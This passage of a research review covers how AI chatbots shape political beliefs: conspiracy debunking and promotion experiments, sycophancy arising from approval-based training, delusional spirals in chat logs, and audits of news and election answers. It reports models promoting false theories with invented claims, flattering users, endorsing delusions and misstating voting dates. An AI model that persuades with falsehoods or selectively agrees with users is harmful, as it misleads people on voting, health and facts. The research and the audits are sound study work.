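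The researchers also tested whether the dialogues made people more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next event. When police caught a second would-be assassin of Trump two months later, people who had completed the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. But the dialogues held after Kirk's assassination had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4).

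### Arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either against the theory ("debunking") or for it (which the researchers call "bunking"). Because all the participants were unsure, similar people heard each side. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

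| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

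The changes are in points on a 0-to-100 scale. There was no control group, but in earlier experiments people who talked about something else hardly changed their beliefs. Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them.

When models were free to lie, arguing for the truth did not consistently shift average belief more than arguing against it. People in the middle of a conversation can't check a dozen claims, and false claims look much like true ones. In the first experiment, participants even rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and more informative. Outright lies don't seem to explain the persuasion either. Claude told the fewest of the three frontier models in the table and had the largest effect, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

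Debunking did better than bunking in some other respects. In the first experiment, debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking. Part of this gap may be due to the limits of the scale, since someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. It isn't known how long the effect of bunking lasts, because the researchers corrected the false claims straight after measuring it. A second AI conversation rebutted the claims one by one and left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but outside an experiment people would not normally be told that the previous chatbot had lied.

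Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the bunking effect from 11.9 to 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85% to produce the overall average of +4.6 (0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5). Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the reduction in the bunking effect, and the model's failure to argue for the theory accounts for the rest.

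The remaining 7.8 points show that a chatbot can mislead with accurate claims, as in the bypass example. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's bunking conversations whose claims were most accurate. A model can correctly state that the CIA once ran secret drug experiments on unwitting people and leave the user to draw a conclusion about vaccines.

One frontier model, GPT-5.2, resisted instructions to promote a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief among people assigned to these conversations fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the results for Claude, Gemini and Grok show that ordinary safeguards did not guarantee this.

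### Believing and sharing

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nothing was posted. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Bunking by Claude and by Grok each increased the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points, and either increase could be due to chance.

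Beliefs had moved about as far in both directions, so the size of the change in belief can't explain the gap. People may worry about their reputation and want to be surer of a claim before repeating it in public than before believing it. If so, AI-promoted conspiracy theories would spread less widely than their effect on belief suggests. But people can still vote or refuse a vaccine because of a belief they never post about.

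### Does a correction teach people to spot falsehoods?

A chatbot that corrects a false belief would be more useful if people also learned to recognise other falsehoods on their own. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated fakes, then discussed their answers with GPT-4o, which could search the web. Afterwards, they judged new items alone.

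Accuracy was 21% higher with the chatbot's help. But on their own after the conversations, people did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The researchers suspect that people had come to rely on the chatbot.

Their other results support a weaker conclusion. Unassisted accuracy *before* each session's conversation did not change significantly over the month, so participants had not clearly got worse at the task. They may have been tired after a long conversation, or less willing to make an effort once the chatbot had been doing the work. The dialogues fairly clearly didn't teach a lasting skill, but a sample of 67 people is too small to show that they destroyed one. The estimate of the benefit is also optimistic, because the researchers had removed the 6 of 55 items that their system got wrong, so participants never had to deal with a chatbot that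 was confidently mistaken.

This is consistent with the lasting effects of debunking, because a person can remember for two months why a particular theory is wrong without getting better at judging new photographs. The chatbot had also been told to persuade people of the right answer, not to teach them how to find it.

### When people think the chatbot is on the other side

Labelling a chatbot as AI made little difference to how well it debunked false beliefs, but warning people that it is politically biased makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. A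 stronger version of the warning added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (16% to 40%). Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% with one. The warning may have reduced the chatbot's effect by somewhat more than 28%, because some people would probably have given a less extreme answer the second time anyway. Everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot about their misconception, so there was no comparison group to show how large that shift was. If it accounted for 0.2 points of the drop in both groups, for example, the warning would have cut the chatbot's effect from 1.0 to 0.66 points, or by about a third.

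People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but the chatbot still changed their minds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans simply ignore evidence from a hostile source.

The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, but in practice the two parties may not hear the same warnings. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, and Trump has often called AI "woke". If one party's leaders keep attacking chatbots, its supporters will benefit less from corrections, even if the corrections are accurate and the chatbot treats both sides alike. They may also have fewer of these conversations. The experiment had everyone talk to the chatbot, but people outside it can choose not to, and the stronger warning made participants less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions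 again (by 0.20 SD).

In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Greater trust would therefore make a chatbot more persuasive whether it lies or tells the truth, so increasing trust would not solve this problem by itself.

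## What happens to beliefs when a chatbot agrees with its user?

The chatbots that debunked conspiracy theories were instructed to argue with their users. Without such instructions, a chatbot more often takes the user's side. Sycophancy differs from deliberate persuasion because nobody has chosen the conclusion. If a man suspects that his town's new water meters overcharge people, a sycophantic chatbot will give him reasons to think so, and it would give a neighbour who trusts the meters reasons to keep trusting them.

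### How training on approval produces sycophancy

In post-training, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two replies human raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that it makes a model more sycophantic when, roughly, the reward model scores replies that endorse a user's false claim higher, on average, than replies that correct it.

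Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model agree much more often. Suppose a user writes that sugar makes children hyperactive, and the model, before this training, would agree in 30% of its replies and correct the user in the rest. If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the usual kind of reward model will score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × 0.41), where β is how strongly it pushes the model towards high scores. With β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, and with β = 5 it rises to 76%. But if the model had agreed in only 1% of its replies at the start, training with β = 5 would raise that to just 7%.

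Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with a user's claim, even if they don't believe the claim themselves, because they find agreement kinder. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Generating more drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one made the language model more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the others.

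### How common it is

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini two-choice questions after the user had stated a view. A model unaffected by the user's view would match it about half the time. Without instructions on how to behave, GPT-5.4-mini matched it 72–80% of the time. On a test of common misconceptions, in which the user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, 60% of the model's final answers were correct. A system prompt telling it to put accuracy before agreement raised that to 82%.

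Chatbots also tend to approve of what their users do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Some of the forum's verdicts may be mistaken, but probably not half of them.

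Newer models still favor the user's view, though the problem does not seem to be getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

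It might seem that only gullible people would be misled by a chatbot that always agrees. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a mathematical model of a perfectly logical user. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe (which is true in the model) or dangerous, and starts out at 50:50. Each round of conversation has four steps:

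1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot draws two facts, such as a study that found no link to autism and a report of an allergic reaction.
3. The bot mentions one of them. An impartial bot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the view she has just voiced.
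4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the next round begins.

Each fact is weak evidence. A fact that points to danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Hearing one multiplies the odds of danger by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, which moves a 50% belief to 60%. A fact pointing the other way cancels it out. If she starts at 50% and hears twelve more facts for danger than for safety, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹² ≈ 130, and she becomes more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

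Since vaccines are safe in the model, each fact has a 40% chance of pointing to danger. A truthful but sycophantic bot can choose between two facts, so it can support a user who voices the false view unless both facts point to safety. There is a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance that both do, so the bot can support her 64% of the time.

| Bot | Chance of hearing a fact for danger after voicing the false view | After voicing the true view |
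|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Sycophantic, may invent facts | 100% | 0% |

At a belief of 50%, the truthful sycophant has no more influence than the impartial bot, because the average of 64% and 16% is 40%. But suppose the user happens to hear three more facts for danger than for safety. She is now 77% sure of the false view and usually voices it, so the chance that the next fact supports it is 0.77 × 64% + 0.23 × 16% ≈ 53%. From here, the conversation is more likely to strengthen her error than to correct it. If the conversation could go on forever, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with 0.8% of those talking to the impartial bot. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) also find a critical threshold in their own model, beyond which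 sycophantic feedback systematically strengthens the user's existing belief.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the bot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of the simulated users became certain of a falsehood. This was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, even if the sycophantic bot told only the truth.

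### Why truth and warnings only partly help

Restricting the bot to true facts reduces the number of spirals because sometimes neither of the facts available to it supports the user. Spirals still occur because she treats the fact the bot selected as a random one. If she knew that the bot always chose the more agreeable of two facts, she would give its support less weight. After she voices the false view, the bot can support her 84% of the time if she is right and 64% of the time if she is wrong, so its support should multiply her odds of being right by only 84/64 ≈ 1.3 instead of 1.5. She would also give more weight to a contradiction, since it means that both facts went against her view.

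A user warned that chatbots can be sycophantic still doesn't know how sycophantic hers is. She has to infer this from how often it agrees with her, but an impartial bot would also agree often if she were right. In the simulations, warned users had far fewer spirals than unwarned ones. But when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic, bots that could invent facts still misled warned users more often than an impartial bot did. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to spot. Warned users were more vulnerable to sycophantic bots that stated only true facts than to those that could invent them, because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias.

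The remaining risk for warned users is small, however. Because they reason correctly from an accurate description of the bots they might meet, no more than about 1% of them, averaged over all degrees of sycophancy, can ever become 99% sure of a falsehood. Real people may do worse. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on anyway.

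The result depends on several other assumptions. One is that the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence. In practice, a sceptical sister or a newspaper would supply facts that the bot had not selected. Another is that every fact is new and independent, though a real chatbot may repeat an argument the user has already taken into account. The user is also assumed always to state a view. If she asked neutral questions, the bot would have nothing to agree with. On the other hand, the bot has only two facts to choose from in each round. With five, the truthful sycophant could support the false view 92% of the time. Chandra and colleagues argue that ordinary people can be no more robust than an ideal reasoner, but this applies only to people who get all their evidence from the chatbot.

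### Testing the idea on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism with a number puzzle. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and it showed them more sequences that fitted the rule.

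| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 gets a true example that can't reveal the mistake. Flattery was not the main problem, since 11.8% of people found the rule with a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and validating. More people dropped out when the sequences were random, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Participants also had no prior stake in the puzzle, and Batista and Griffiths say it is not yet known whether political beliefs work the same way.

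Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political beliefs directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that was instructed to validate their views, instructed to question them, or given neither instruction, while a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and questioning ones did the opposite.

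The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots provide facts and others only agree or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which the harm comes from a biased selection of facts. Participants also regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what they heard. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models without special instructions, so the experiments show only what deliberately sycophantic chatbots can do.

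Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. Its users felt 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic one left people worse off than having no conversation would have.

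### When sycophantic advice brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group with no chatbot, and their result contradicts the simple account. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT.

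The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 SD smaller than without a chatbot, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to grow. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations favoured the participant's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

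A likely explanation is that the other 38% of considerations were ones people had not thought of. If users expect some flattery, they can discount the supportive part and still learn from the rest. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the default chatbot gave people almost nothing that conflicted with their guess. The effect of sycophancy therefore depends on how much contrary information users still receive. Few of the 30 decisions involved party politics, where people may be less willing to use such information.

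Naveed and Fain asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions with chatbots, including a ban on single-use plastics. Participants changed their opinion ratings in 36–39% of discussions, whether the chatbot was objective, sycophantic or given no special instructions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 4% for the chatbot without instructions, though the overall evidence that the chatbots differed in their effect on confidence was borderline.

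Long use might affect beliefs more than one conversation does. In part of *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their certainty about their views did not grow and was no higher than that of people with a neutral chatbot. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, which may have prevented the build-up that the spiral model predicts.

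### How much agreement people want

If users preferred ever more agreeable chatbots, competition would push companies to supply them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

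Users do not seem to want more sycophancy than they already get. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the explicitly sycophantic chatbots no higher for respect, satisfaction and trust than the one without instructions, but they rated the objective chatbot lower. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but they might lose some goodwill by making them much less so. Part of that loss might be avoidable, because people may have disliked how the objective chatbot disagreed with them.

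### Delusional spirals

In the most serious cases, people have developed bizarre beliefs after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. One of them, Torres, had no history of mental illness, but on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut off his family. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths.

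*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An LLM labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, under a broad definition that included simply summarising what the user had said. 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ideas for travelling faster than light.

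*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a 2026 study of who influenced whom in such conversations, found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's delusions fits the messages much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages and the users in 15% of theirs. These findings are consistent with a spiral of mutual reinforcement, but they don't establish what the users would have believed without a chatbot. The users were also selected because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

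The choice of model seems to matter. Most of the messages that Moore and colleagues could trace to a model involved GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' responses to delusional users, reviewers described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious. GPT-5 more often challenged the user, though sometimes only after a sentence that seemed to validate the belief.

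These cases are good evidence that some people come to serious harm in highly sycophantic conversations, but they are a weak basis for conclusions about ordinary political beliefs. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day about its awakening is in a different situation from someone who asks it about rent control twice a month and also hears about the subject from colleagues and the news.

### Does sycophancy polarise the public?

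As of early December 2026, no study appears to have shown that sycophancy makes a population more polarised. Most persuasion experiments couldn't detect this effect because they measure average opinion. If a chatbot moves one person from 40 to 35 on a scale and another from 60 to 65, the average stays at 50 while the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30.

Chatbots appear to give users different answers depending on their politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which LLMs posed as users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This behaviour could polarise people, but the audit could not test whether it does because its users were simulated.

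*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarisation fell among real Democrats and Republicans who talked with chatbots that departed from what people expect of their own side or the other. This does not show that agreeable chatbots increase polarisation, especially since Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice narrowed differences. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly give people an agreeable or a neutral assistant for months, let them use it as they liked, and then compare how far apart the parties' supporters were in each group. The effect might be small even if sycophancy does polarise, because people seldom discuss politics with their chatbots.

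## What do people learn when they ask AI about news and elections?

A chatbot can mislead people by getting a fact wrong, even if it doesn't argue or flatter. It has many chances to, because most political use of chatbots is practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of users' messages about politics. Whether people end up better informed depends on the quality of the answers and on where they would otherwise have looked.

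### How many people ask

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its *Digital News Report 2026* (Egan, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of them get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call chatbots their main source. Press Gazette reports that use did not rise in the UK or the US.

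American surveys also suggest that few people rely on chatbots for news. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults said they did so often or sometimes, and 75% said never. When another Pew poll asked where people turn first for breaking news, 1% named a chatbot, 28% a search engine and 36% their preferred news organisation, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*

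These figures leave out AI text that people never asked for. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read these summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. That figure includes anyone who ever reads them, a much looser measure than getting news from a chatbot every week, and many summaries have nothing to do with news. Still, many people who go to a search engine first probably get an AI's version of events without choosing to.

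The most detailed election survey comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,499 people in the four days after the 2024 general election. They estimate that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. But when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, compared with 54% who named television. That 9% is close to the 8% Pew found for the 2026 American election.

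### What counts as a bad answer

The best-known test of how AI assistants answer news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added their own questions, bringing the total to over 3,000 answers, but the main figures come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

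Journalists graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it distinguished opinion from fact, and on whether it attributed views to a broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue.

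Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, which includes the accuracy of quotations, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). An answer can be entirely true and still fail on sourcing, for example if it links to a page that doesn't contain the claim or gives no link at all.

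| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem, and the wording of the questions may have contributed. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often responded by writing that something was true "according to" the broadcaster, but linked to another site or gave no link. The journalists noted such unsupported attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that the request prompted them. Few ordinary users would begin a question that way, so Gemini may mislead them about sources less often than the test suggests. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from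 45% to about 34%.

The accuracy result is harder to dismiss, because all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers. At a 20% error rate, and if errors were independent, someone who asked five such questions would have about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one answer with a significant accuracy problem.

Many errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of all questions, so they usually answered even when they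 lacked a good answer.

The journalists did not grade news articles or ordinary search results by the same criteria, so the study can't show whether the assistants are worse than what people would otherwise have read. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with AI companies for readers' attention, but readers can easily check the published examples, such as an assistant naming the wrong Pope.

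Many users don't seem to notice a problem. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate. Americans who get news from chatbots are warier. According to Pew Research Center, about half say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24% find it easy to tell what is true.

### Have the answers improved?

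The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to put down to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of 362 and then 237 answers. The comparison is rough because the BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

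Newer tests still find many errors. The evaluator Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and published the results in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Like the EBU's 45%, the 90% can include answers with correct facts if the graders disliked their sources. The 36% is more informative because it counts only factual errors, but a single wrong date in a long answer is enough to count.

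### Where and when to vote

People who are misinformed about how to vote can lose their vote, and they may discover the mistake too late. In a 2024 test that PBS reported on, chatbots suggested polling places that did not exist. Such glaring errors had become rarer by the 2026 midterms, but answers often left out information voters needed.

States United, an American organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Its *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but the answers were incomplete and inconsistent. Fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website, where they could have checked the rest of the answer.

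*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that 12% of chatbot answers could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. Another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or the accepted ways to prove identity. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Answers that were accurate, specific and complete |
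|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark | 61% |

Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. A voter who trusted that answer would have found the polling station closed. The gap between the best and worst models suggests that much of the problem is avoidable. A simple remedy is for chatbots to always link to the official site.

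### Who to vote for

Some voters also want help choosing candidates. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) used chatbots to compare candidates for governor in a table, check viral claims and research minor races that get little news coverage. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by his own criteria. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots have recommended candidates.

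A chatbot can adapt its answers to what a voter says without being biased, since someone who cares most about refugees needs different facts from someone who cares about taxes. But if two people ask what a senator has done on immigration, and one has mentioned being a Republican, both should get the same record. The EBU's toolkit counts undue sensitivity to wording, including sycophancy, as a type of failure. The audit of ChatGPT's memory before the midterms found a slight lean of this kind. Batista, who ran the number-puzzle experiment on sycophancy, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that suit a voter's leaning, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

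Johnson's conversation also shows how an answer can be lopsided without favouring either party. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several bills and policies that the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported. It had found less about the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and did not fill the gap with generic Democratic positions. This was honest, but it left Johnson knowing more about one candidate than the other. This will tend to happen in any race where one candidate has a long public record.

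### Do people end up better informed?

An experiment by Luettgau and colleagues with 1,147 British adults measured what people learned, which the tests of answers' accuracy did not. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings change without any research.

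Researching a topic made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by an estimated 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of search changed this effect by an estimated 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

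The interval includes the possibilities that chatbots teach people about a third less than search does and that they teach half more. According to the paper, it extends past both ends of the range of differences that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. It would have to lie inside that range to show that the two tools are equivalent. The experiment therefore found no sign of a difference, but it did not show that there is none.

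In a second experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic did not change how much people learned. The result does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which persuasive chatbots shifted opinions by about ten points, because this experiment measured learning rather than opinion change. The persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random, so any shifts towards and away from the truth could have cancelled out.

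Other experiments find that chatbots help. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans look into crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and about as much as Google users. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a conventional digital guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This is perhaps the most encouraging result, because the chatbot was compared with a reliable source.

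However, equal averages can hide differences between groups. Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

People can learn from assistants that often get things wrong, partly because search results contain errors too and an answer with one bad citation can still leave its reader better informed than before. Reliability also depends on the topic. Luettgau and colleagues chose long-running issues that a model's training text covers extensively, while the assistants the EBU tested did worst on fast-moving stories. A chatbot will probably explain how immigration has changed over a decade about as well as a search engine would, but be much less reliable about this morning's news.

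The comparison between chatbots and search is also going out of date. The British experiment did not use the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web. Search engines now show AI summaries, so a voter who uses a search engine instead of a chatbot may still get an AI answer.

### What happens to the publishers

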